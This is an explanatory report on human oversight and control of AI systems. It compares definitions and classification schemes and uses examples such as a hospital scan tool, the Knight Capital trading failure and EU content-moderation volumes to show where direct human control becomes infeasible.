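# Human Oversight of AI: Where Direct Human Control Is Infeasible and Where It Is Required

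## What human oversight, human control and self-assessment mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does and stepping in to reduce the risks it creates. Many laws and ethical codes call for it, but how much a person can do depends on the system. An automatic brake in a car has a fraction of a second to act after it detects an obstacle. If it had to wait for the driver to confirm, the car would crash before the driver could answer. By contrast, when a public office uses software to help decide benefit claims and the software recommends refusing one, the claimant may lose the rent money, but the decision doesn't have to be made that day. An official has time to open the file, call the claimant and overrule the software.

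Both need governing, because a brake that reacts to a shadow on a motorway can kill people too. But a person has time to decide only in the benefit office, so whoever governs the brake has to do most of that work before the car leaves the factory and the rest after something has gone wrong.

Having time for oversight does not mean that anyone uses it. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a record of Canadian parliamentary proceedings, a speaker used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks over the machine's result for three to five seconds. The speaker said human intervention is meaningful only when people have enough time to understand the decision, and enough training and support to make it. The fuller idea is usually called meaningful human control, which means that the person has the knowledge, time, authority and responsibility to change the outcome.

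### Control and oversight

People who write about AI policy often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to distinguish them. They use "control" for technical and operational measures that work before or during a system's operation and are meant to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, corrects them, or gives an organisation reasons to avoid future ones. Manheim and Homewood build partly on a 2017 review by Cullen and Brennan of how company boards supervise managers, which found the same confusion of terms. Cullen and Brennan defined control as observing and being able to act directly, and oversight as watching what others do, with or without intervening later.

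Control in this sense doesn't require anyone to supervise the system as it runs. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection system, which runs too fast for that. Engineers define in advance what it may do, and the machinery enforces those limits. This works because the engineers can describe the system and every situation in which the limits have to hold. Where the surroundings change, or where nobody has bounded what a system may do, that description is missing and the limits will have gaps. An automatic brake is probably an intermediate case, because engineers know the physics of stopping a car better than they know what can turn up in a street.

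Oversight has a different weakness, since it depends on somebody noticing the failure and being able to do something about it. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment in time can reverse it. An appeal can restore a wrongly refused benefit, though perhaps not the home the claimant lost while waiting. Nobody can reverse a collision, so an accident report about the brake is useful for making later cars safer. Manheim and Homewood count liability for harm as oversight for a similar reason, because the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand.

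The distinction between oversight and control is less firm than it looks, as Manheim and Homewood admit. Suppose a human inspector at the end of an automated production line rejects faulty goods. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector is part of its control. If the system is only the production line, the inspector is overseeing it, even though the job is the same. Manheim and Homewood reply, reasonably, that the choice still matters because it affects how managers document and run the system. A harder case is what they call active oversight, where a person monitors a system in real time and may intervene before harm occurs, because that intervention is control by their own definition. They answer that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. This is consistent, but it splits one person's job in two, so that watching the screen counts as oversight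 and pressing the stop button counts as control.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it, and the paper counts all of this as oversight. Because the activity must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it, and a colleague who happens to spot a mistake doesn't count. On this view, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

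The definition covers a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient before anyone acts on it, and a developer who notices over some weeks that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. Gaube and colleagues intend it for fast-moving cases such as autonomous vehicles as well as slow and weighty ones such as medical and judicial decisions.

From here on, this report uses "human oversight" broadly to mean monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, in real time or afterwards. "Human control" means that a person, or a limit set in advance, prevents or changes what the system does, before or while it acts. This mostly follows Manheim and Homewood's definition. "Direct human control" is narrower and means that a person approves, changes or stops individual actions before they take effect.

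Human oversight and human control overlap. An official who reads a proposed refusal and stops it exercises both oversight and direct control. Engineers who program thresholds into an automatic brake exercise control over it, even though nobody watches it operate. When the same engineers read crash reports, they oversee the brake but exercise no further control until they change its software. People often disagree about whether a system is "under human control" because some mean direct control, others mean limits programmed in advance, and others mean oversight.

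### Trustworthy AI in the 2019 Ethics Guidelines

Much of the European vocabulary on human oversight of AI comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019. The European Commission had set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write them, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. A public consultation on the first draft drew more than 500 comments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Many organisations had already published ethical principles for AI. The group wanted to turn principles into steps that developers could follow, partly because it worried that signing up to voluntary guidelines might otherwise become mere public relations.

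Trustworthy AI has three components in the Guidelines, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises. It should be lawful, meaning that it complies with the applicable laws; ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social setting. Robustness is on the list because systems built with good intentions can still do harm. The group then worked downwards from the general to the particular. From fundamental rights it drew four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and from the principles seven requirements:

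- human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices and supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety: it withstands attacks and gives accurate, repeatable results
- privacy and data governance: personal data stays protected, and the data is of good quality
- transparency: people can trace how it reached a result, and know that they are dealing with a machine
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it
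- societal and environmental well-being: its effects on society and on nature count too
- accountability: somebody answers for what it does

The group's most concrete guidance was a list of questions for checking each requirement, which it tested with outside organisations in 2019 and reworked into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI of July 2020.

Oversight is a separate requirement on the list, but it depends on several of the others. An overseer can't trace a bad decision that nobody logged, and logging comes under transparency. Robustness includes a fall-back plan for system failures and, where possible, ways to reverse the system's errors. Accountability includes audits, and redress for people the system has treated unjustly. An organisation that appoints a reviewer but neglects the other requirements formally meets the oversight requirement, but makes effective oversight difficult.

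The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day, endorsed the seven requirements and stressed that they create no new legal obligations. The Commission wanted people to apply the requirements in proportion to the stakes. A system that might suggest an unsuitable book needs less strict supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer.

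### Two statements about the limits of oversight

In that policy paper, the Commission wrote that oversight may take a human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command approach. Roughly, these mean, respectively, that a person can intervene in every decision, that a person monitors the system and can step in, or that people decide whether and when to use the system. A footnote adds that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

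The brake example shows why it may be impossible. The Commission did not explain why it might be undesirable, but others have. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person only approves what the computer has already decided, which looks like oversight but changes nothing. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can introduce errors and biases, and that a badly designed role can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Expense is another reason, since a service that makes millions of small decisions might not exist if someone had to check each one.

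The Commission also wrote that, all else being equal, a system that people can oversee less closely needs "more extensive testing and stricter governance". For the brake, making up for reduced oversight would mean long testing before sale and close attention to failures afterwards.

This is hard to dispute as a general aim, but it doesn't specify how many hours of testing a manufacturer needs to make up for the absence of a person, or whether testing can make up for it in every kind of case. EU data protection law suggests that it can't. As the Commission noted in the same paper, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit would probably qualify. Showing that the software is nearly always correct would not, by itself, answer a claimant who relied on that right.

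If less oversight calls for more testing, a company may conclude that more oversight allows for less testing, and cite a human reviewer to justify limited testing. Whether that is justified depends on whether the reviewer can actually change the outcome. A reviewer who spends three to five seconds on each case would not justify much reduction in testing. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that announcing a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision. The developer or user has to argue, for each risk, that the particular arrangement is sufficient, and for some systems no existing arrangement will be. The Commission's human-in-command approach also allows for such cases, since it includes the choice not to use an AI system in a given situation.

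The Guidelines remain voluntary, but a binding law, the EU's AI Act of 2024, recalls them in *Recital 27*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its legal rules. In the recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, human agency and oversight means among other things that people can appropriately control and oversee the system. The recital does not distinguish between controlling and overseeing.

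International and American texts are no more precise. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It asks those who develop or operate AI to put in place safeguards appropriate to the context, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats oversight more as a matter of organisation. In its accompanying guidance, NIST advises organisations to document the requirements, roles and responsibilities for human oversight of systems in use. For high-risk settings, according to a copy of the guidance on myctrl.tools, they should also evaluate before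 deployment how well the oversight procedures work.

### Who judges, and who is responsible

Somebody has to decide whether a system has been tested enough and whether its oversight is real. In a self-assessment, the organisation judges its own system against a list of questions or requirements. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both the developer and the user judges it. The Commission's 2019 paper accepted both internal and external auditors, but called for external auditing to be possible especially where an application affects fundamental rights, including in safety-critical applications. By that standard, both the benefit software and the brake should be open to outside examination. Manheim and Homewood go further, arguing that outsiders can't tell a claim of oversight from safety-themed publicity unless the documentation behind it is public or has been externally reviewed.

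A conformity assessment is the legal counterpart of these exercises, generally a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. The AI Act applies it to high-risk AI systems, which are systems in certain listed uses or regulated products that must meet strict requirements, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which contains the Act's definitions, describes conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system has fulfilled those requirements. This definition does not specify who carries out the assessment, but a "conformity assessment body" is by definition a third party that tests, certifies or inspects.

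The Act also divides responsibility between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, so a private motorist is not a deployer. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act as amended to July 2026, keeps both definitions unchanged.

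In the benefit case, the software company is the provider and the public office is the deployer. If the office builds the system itself and puts it into service under its own name, it is both. When the two are separate, each controls only part of the oversight. The company decides what the official sees on the screen and whether there is a button for overruling the recommendation, while the office decides how many files the official must close in a day.

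## Forms of human oversight and how they are classified

An organisation that uses an AI system often divides its share of the oversight among several people. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital with an AI tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspect regions and estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. If the tool and the doctor both miss a bleed, treatment is delayed, and if both see one that isn't there, the patient may undergo unnecessary treatment. Outside direct patient care, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

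All of these people oversee the tool in some sense, but researchers disagree about what to call each role and whether every role counts as oversight. To illustrate the differences, suppose the tool also moves scans with suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologists' queue without anyone's approval. A diagnosis still requires a doctor.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI gave fuller definitions of the three forms of oversight that the Commission had named in 2019:

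- Human-in-the-loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during the system's design cycle, and they monitor its operation.
- Human-in-command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it, set how much discretion staff keep, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

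Engineers generally use "on the loop" for live supervision, so applying the term to design is unusual. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) repeats the standard definitions from the debate about autonomous weapons. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* likewise defines "human-supervised" weapons by the operator's ability to override them, so helping to design such a weapon doesn't count as being on the loop.

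Suppose a technician at the hospital sets the probability at which a scan moves up the queue and checks the statistics once a month. The technician is on the loop by the expert group's definition. Nobody is on the loop by the weapons definition, because nobody can step in when the tool leaves an urgent scan at the bottom of the queue. The expert group also lets organisations tick as many of the three forms as apply. The hospital could correctly tick them all, with the radiologist in the loop, the technician on it and the committee in command, but this wouldn't show which decisions each person can change.

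In machine learning, "in the loop" can also describe people who label examples or rate outputs to improve a model. A radiologist who labels old scans for the developer of a diagnostic tool is in the loop in this sense, even though the labeling doesn't affect any current patient's diagnosis.

Some writers match the forms to levels of risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve human-on-the-loop for low-risk systems and call for human-in-the-loop where the risk is medium or high. They cite the EU's 2019 guidelines for their definitions but use the terms differently. Their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which the expert group would probably call human-in-the-loop. The matching also does not work for systems that are both dangerous and fast, such as an automatic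 brake, which is high-risk by any ordinary standard but acts too quickly for anyone to be in the loop.

### Levels of automation, and the case for teaming

An older approach measures how much of the job the computer does. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
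2. The computer helps by determining the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did.
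8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the person anything.

The marked scan is roughly at level 3, because the doctor need not accept the tool's suggestion. The queue is at level 7 if the radiologists see each change only afterwards. So the scale can classify each function of the tool but not the tool as a whole.

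Sheridan later admitted that the scale was rudimentary and that he had never intended it as a guideline. It still spread to aviation, self-driving cars, the US Army and elsewhere. Tsamados and colleagues identify four weaknesses in the scale and in the wider approach behind it, supervisory control, in which a person supervises a machine much as a manager supervises a subordinate.

Supervisors can lose track of what the system is doing. The US Patriot missile system has fired on friendly forces and detected targets that didn't exist, and an Army investigation found that its operators commonly lost awareness of what was in the air. A fixed division of labour can also stop fitting when circumstances change. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool reads its images less well, assigning the tool a level on a scale doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing. Supervisors also come to trust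 a system that has performed well for a long time, and stop checking it. They tend to focus on technical performance and neglect social and legal risks. Staff might track how many bleeds the tool finds without checking whether some groups of patients wait longer because of it.

Tsamados and colleagues think these problems get worse with foundation models, large general-purpose models that work faster than people can follow and don't behave the same way every time. They propose human-machine teaming instead, in which the person and the system adjust who does what as they work. They describe supervision as "negative control", in which people step in when something has gone wrong. In a team, people would shape the work throughout. The head-scan tool might warn that its training included few patients who have had skull surgery, and leave those scans to the radiologist. The radiologist might tell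 the tool that a patient takes blood thinners and have it check the scan again.

A team needs a shared understanding of each member's abilities and limits, which is a problem for the proposal if foundation models cannot identify their own limitations. The paper partly acknowledges this by listing that inability among the reasons supervision fails, but the inability would damage a team at least as much. The paper also concedes that research on teaming has mostly aimed at better results and treated control as a side issue.

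Manheim and Homewood instead think the scale fails because it charts who decides and who acts, while most problems arise in how people make sense of a situation before deciding. They also argue that Tsamados and colleagues focus on control during operation and so leave out what oversight can do where nobody can supervise in real time.

### A gate or a switch

At level 5 of the scale, the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) base a classification on this difference. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

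Human oversight can act as a gate, as when a doctor must make the diagnosis, or as a switch, as when a radiologist can move a scan back up a queue that an AI tool has reordered. If nobody is available at three in the morning, the diagnosis waits, but the tool keeps reordering the queue, even when it is wrong.

A person who monitors a system but never intervenes may be in the loop or on the loop. If the rules require the person's signature before a decision takes effect, the person is in the loop, even if signing has become routine. If the decision takes effect without the person's approval, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux still see value in this monitoring, because the person would have stopped a bad decision.

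They also separate three kinds of on-the-loop involvement by timing. In the synchronous kind, a person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. In the asynchronous kind, a person reviews past decisions and changes how the system will handle later ones, as the senior radiologist might do through audits. In the anticipatory kind, a person sets limits beforehand and revises them based on experience. Their example is a car's emergency braking, where a person may be able to adjust the sensitivity in advance.

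Anticipatory involvement resembles the design work in the expert group's definition of human-on-the-loop, but is narrower. Baum and Laux count a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life only as design. The technician who keeps adjusting the hospital's threshold is therefore on the loop, but an engineer who permanently set the tool's architecture years ago is not.

Baum and Laux's most disputable claim is that true human oversight is always on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. By this definition, someone who must approve every decision but does so without thinking is in the loop but is not an overseer. Baum and Laux apply the same reasoning to European law. They think the AI Act's oversight duty requires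 that a person be able to intervene, while the data protection rule on solely automated decisions is usually read as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect.

The example of the thoughtless clicker shows that acting as a gate isn't enough for oversight, but it doesn't rule out that a gate can also be an overseer. A trained radiologist who examines every AI-drafted report and holds back the bad ones seems to do everything their definition of an overseer requires. The radiologist is excluded only if we also assume that an overseer must stand outside the process. Baum and Laux reply that one person can have both roles, acting as a gate when supplying a necessary approval and as an overseer when checking the system. This splits one person's job in two, as Manheim and Homewood's definitions do.

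The split has a practical basis, though, because people whose work keeps a process running may lack the distance to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level of the organisation, or designing the system to show where the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The hospital could have a second radiologist read a sample of scans without the tool's markings.

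Independence also matters to their distinction between complementary and hybrid intelligence. In complementary intelligence, the person could in principle have reached the same judgment without the system. In hybrid intelligence, the system has shaped how the person perceives the problem. They describe an intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has come, over time, from an early-warning system's predictions. The doctor can still override the system, but is less able to notice the kinds of danger it overlooks. This is a problem for human-machine teaming, because a closer partnership makes the person's check on the system less independent.

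### What the person's answer can change

People who act as gates can differ in how much they are able to do there. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models this with an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with the answer. In this model the person is the oracle. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and an emergency stop doesn't count as a different output. This gives three set-ups.

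In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine finish or stop it, and no answer they give would change its result. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function by itself, meaning that it has an output for every input.

In endpoint action, the machine sends a person exactly one question, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a machine converts a problem into a single question for the oracle and returns the oracle's answer unchanged.

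In involved interaction, the machine submits more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance, and keeps computing between answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine may query the oracle as many times as needed and use the answers in any way.

A radiologist who can only release or block the tool's report on the head scan is doing trivial monitoring. One who looks at the marked scan and writes the diagnosis is performing an endpoint action. Involved interaction means the radiologist can add the patient's history, question a marked region and have the tool analyse the scan again as often as necessary.

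A long questionnaire doesn't by itself amount to involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues show that a machine with a fixed series of questions could instead present every combination of answers as one large choice at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions become one choice among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options. No person could use such a menu, so the equivalence is mathematical rather than practical. They also warn that it's easy to show that a person is in the loop but much harder to show how much that person contributes. A developer could have the machine ask the person real questions that it could answer just as well itself, or ask for the person's judgment and then ignore it.

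Chiodo and colleagues see the greatest potential for safety in involved interaction, because people have more chances to catch errors and bring in their own values. But it also makes the process less predictable and makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible for the result.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: failures of the AI components, of the workflow, of the interface between person and machine, of the person, and of outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. They find all five in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her. The workflow required an employee to keep hands and feet hovering over the controls without touching them, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The set-up made it possible to watch a video at the wheel,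 and the employee was allegedly looking at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law then failed to hold the company accountable.

They classify the Uber car as trivial monitoring, where a passive person easily becomes tired or too trusting. Endpoint action depends more on the information the person receives at the one moment when they must act. Their example is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where the alarm system did not use AI. The alarm didn't give the exact location, a guard climbed to the wrong attic, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

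### Oversight by time and by level

Much of the hospital's oversight happens far from any single scan. In 2021 Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum published a framework for autonomous weapons, which Tsamados and colleagues and Manheim and Homewood both apply to AI more widely. It crosses three periods (before, during and after deployment) with three layers. The technical layer is the machinery, the sociotechnical layer is people working with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that set the rules. For the head-scan tool, the nine boxes might contain the following:

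| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Engineers test the tool on the hospital's own scans | Software withholds a score when an image is too poor | Engineers trace missed bleeds through the logs |
| **Sociotechnical** | Radiologists learn the tool's typical errors | The radiologist checks and overrides the tool | A senior radiologist audits a sample of diagnoses |
| **Governance** | The hospital decides which patients to use it for | A designated manager can suspend it at any hour | A committee reviews incidents |

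Verdiesen and colleagues had no established mechanism for governance during deployment to include in their framework. Tsamados and colleagues mention continuous auditing as one that has appeared since. A hospital could easily have the same gap. If only a committee that meets once a month may suspend an AI tool, nobody has the authority to suspend it between meetings.

The periods before, during and after operation are easier to tell apart for a weapon, which operates for a short time, than for hospital software that runs for years. Manheim and Homewood therefore count a review of past decisions as "after" even while the system is still running. They would use "control" for only four of the nine boxes, the technical and sociotechnical measures before and during operation, and "oversight" for the other five.

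Gaube and colleagues sort overseers into three layers by what they look at and what they can change. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, such as one patient's report. Systemic oversight covers patterns over many cases and can lead to retraining the tool or reorganising the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for example when a compliance officer orders retraining on the basis of patient reports. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass a problem to another layer. For example, a radiologist who overrides the tool for the fifth time in a week can correct the patient's report and alert the people responsible for the model.

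This classification makes it easier to see who is responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

Manheim and Homewood classify oversight as active when people are continuously involved and passive when they aren't, and also by whether it prevents a failure, remedies one, or only makes future failures less likely. Their example of active, preventive oversight is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail before its release. Red-teaming is clearly meant to prevent failures, but it fits poorly with their description of active oversight as real-time monitoring. The hospital's staff could red-team the tool by giving it unusually difficult scans.

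Passive oversight can also be preventive. The safety officer might get an automatic alert that the share of scans with suspected bleeds has suddenly dropped, and could suspend the tool before it missed more bleeds. If an audit finds a missed bleed and the hospital calls the patient back, the oversight is remedial. Reports of accidents and near misses serve only to prevent later failures. Manheim and Homewood see this as a strong argument against letting companies keep accidents secret or settle claims without admitting fault, since other organisations then learn nothing.

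### One approval, several labels

To illustrate the disagreements, suppose the tool drafts a report that reaches the ward only after a radiologist clicks "approve".

| Classification | Question it answers | The radiologist's click |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Where can people intervene? | Human-in-the-loop |
| Sheridan and Verplank | How much does the computer do? | Level 5 |
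| Baum and Laux | Would the decision happen without the person? | In the loop, and not oversight in itself |
| Chiodo and colleagues | What can the person's answer change? | Trivial monitoring if the only alternative is to reject the draft |
| Verdiesen and colleagues | When does control happen, and in which layer? | Sociotechnical, during deployment |
| Gaube and colleagues | What do overseers watch and change? | Real-time oversight, if the hospital has assigned and trained the radiologist for it |
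| Manheim and Homewood | Does it prevent failures, or find and correct them? | Control or active oversight, depending on whether the system includes the radiologist |

Most of these labels are compatible because they answer different questions, but Baum and Laux conflict more sharply with Chiodo and colleagues. Chiodo and colleagues would classify the radiologist's role as trivial monitoring, which they equate with a human-on-the-loop, because the radiologist can stop the report but can't alter its text. Baum and Laux would place the same radiologist in the loop, because no report goes out without the radiologist's click. If the hospital let the radiologist rewrite the draft, Chiodo and colleagues would reclassify the arrangement as endpoint action, while Baum and Laux would still place the radiologist in the loop. If the hospital instead released every draft after ten minutes unless someone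 objected, Baum and Laux would move the radiologist from in the loop to on the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would still call this trivial monitoring, even though a report would now reach the ward if the radiologist was too busy to respond.

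## What makes direct human control infeasible

Direct human control can be infeasible because an AI system acts too fast, produces too much to review affordably, or produces work that people can't check. Suppose a hospital releases every AI-drafted report unless a radiologist objects within ten minutes. If the limit were half a second, nobody could read the draft in time. If a thousand drafts arrived every hour, enough radiologists could read them all, but the hospital would probably refuse to pay that many. Even a radiologist with plenty of time might let a bad report through if it relied on a measurement that no doctor can check by eye.

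"Infeasible" describes all of these situations, but they call for different answers. When nobody can act in time, engineers have to set limits in advance or slow the system down. When review costs too much, an organisation can increase the budget, check a sample, or review only the decisions people complain about. Extra time and staff don't help a reviewer who can't tell a good output from a bad one. That reviewer needs evidence from another source, and if there is none, the developer has to show through testing that the system works before anyone relies on it.

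In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid says a person needs time, knowledge and skill to override a system. His list leaves out money, which often determines how many people have them.

### Time to notice, understand, decide and act

A person can directly control an action only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm*

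A person has to act between the first sign of trouble and the moment harm occurs, and the machine must also stop within that time. Sometimes outside events leave little time, as when a child runs in front of a car. But poor design can also waste available time, as in the Uber crash, where the software detected the pedestrian seconds before it warned the employee at the wheel.

A trading failure at the American stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows both effects. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight's software was an ordinary automated order router, and the SEC's order mentions no machine learning, but the problem of speed is the same.

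The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The new code reused a flag, a setting that switches a function on, that had previously activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. When the market opened, orders that reached that server set off Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it no longer counted what it had already traded.

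In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's order router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Nobody could have approved those trades one by one. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

Still, 45 minutes is a long time to take to stop a machine. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The failures before and after that had much to do with how Knight had arranged the work. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted positions landed in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly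 tell where the unwanted ones came from. The monitoring screen lagged at high volumes and didn't show each account's limits.

Knight also had no procedure to guide its staff in such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because incoming orders then triggered the old function on those servers too.

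The trades were too fast for people to approve each one, but people could still have disconnected the router after a few minutes or intervened before the market opened. The SEC found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the firm's $6.65 billion in unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted almost at once.

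Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's safeguards and concluded that they met the SEC's rule on market access. Its review did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### When the person is out of reach

An operator who controls a machine from a distance also depends on the connection. A slow link adds to the time needed to notice a problem and to the time needed to act on it. If the link fails, the operator cannot send commands at all, even with hours to spare and the right response ready.

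Automatic shutdown when the link fails is safe for some systems and dangerous for others. McDermid points out that a self-driving car may need only a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a vessel at sea might have to keep operating for several days to reach port. The vessel could also stay where it is and wait for a rescue crew. Either way, its owner has to know before departure that it can operate without help until it reaches port or the crew arrives.

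Human control can become infeasible when a system's use changes, even if nothing in the system fails. Manheim and Homewood imagine a self-driving car whose designers assumed that an adult passenger could take over in heavy rain. That assumption becomes false when a family uses the car to transport children without an adult. Similarly, a car that pulls over and waits for instructions relies on somebody noticing, which may not happen if it is delivering parcels with nobody inside. The software is the same in each case, so somebody has to notice that the use has changed, because retesting the software wouldn't reveal the problem.

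### Too many decisions

A person may have all day for one decision and a million decisions waiting. Reviewing every one of them is possible only if

*decisions per day × minutes per decision ≤ reviewers × minutes each reviewer works per day*

Reviewing one million decisions a day at two minutes each would take about 33,300 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, this would require about 5,600 reviewers. Checking a random 1% of the decisions would require about 56.

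Large online platforms make millions of moderation decisions a day. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to give reasons when they remove or restrict what users post, and to file each statement of reasons in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. At a recent count, the database held about 3.8 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, submitted by 367 platforms. Software had made 43% of them without human involvement, or roughly 9.1 million a day. Reviewing those decisions at two minutes each would take people about 303,000 hours a day.

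The numbers are smaller for a single company. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review, according to company figures reported by Social Media Today. The automatic removals averaged about 541,000 a day.

Users' appeals are a third possible workload. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in about two years, or some 226,000 a day.

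| Workload | Decisions a day | Reviewers for all of them | Reviewers for a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 1,000,000 | 5,600 | 56 |
| Fully automated decisions in the EU database | 9,100,000 | 50,500 | 505 |
| TikTok's automatic removals in the EU | 541,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Decisions that users appealed | 226,000 | 1,260 | 13 |

These figures count only the reviewers on duty on a given day, so companies would need to employ perhaps 40% more to cover weekends. Review on this scale is physically possible, but if an hour of review cost €20, checking every automated decision in the database would cost around €6 million a day, or €2.2 billion a year, spread over hundreds of companies.

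TikTok reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU in its latest disclosure, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If they are all fully occupied, reviewing every automatic removal would take about 4,200 more, bringing the total to around a quarter above the October 2024 figure. Hiring them would be expensive, but it would be hard to argue that TikTok couldn't afford it.

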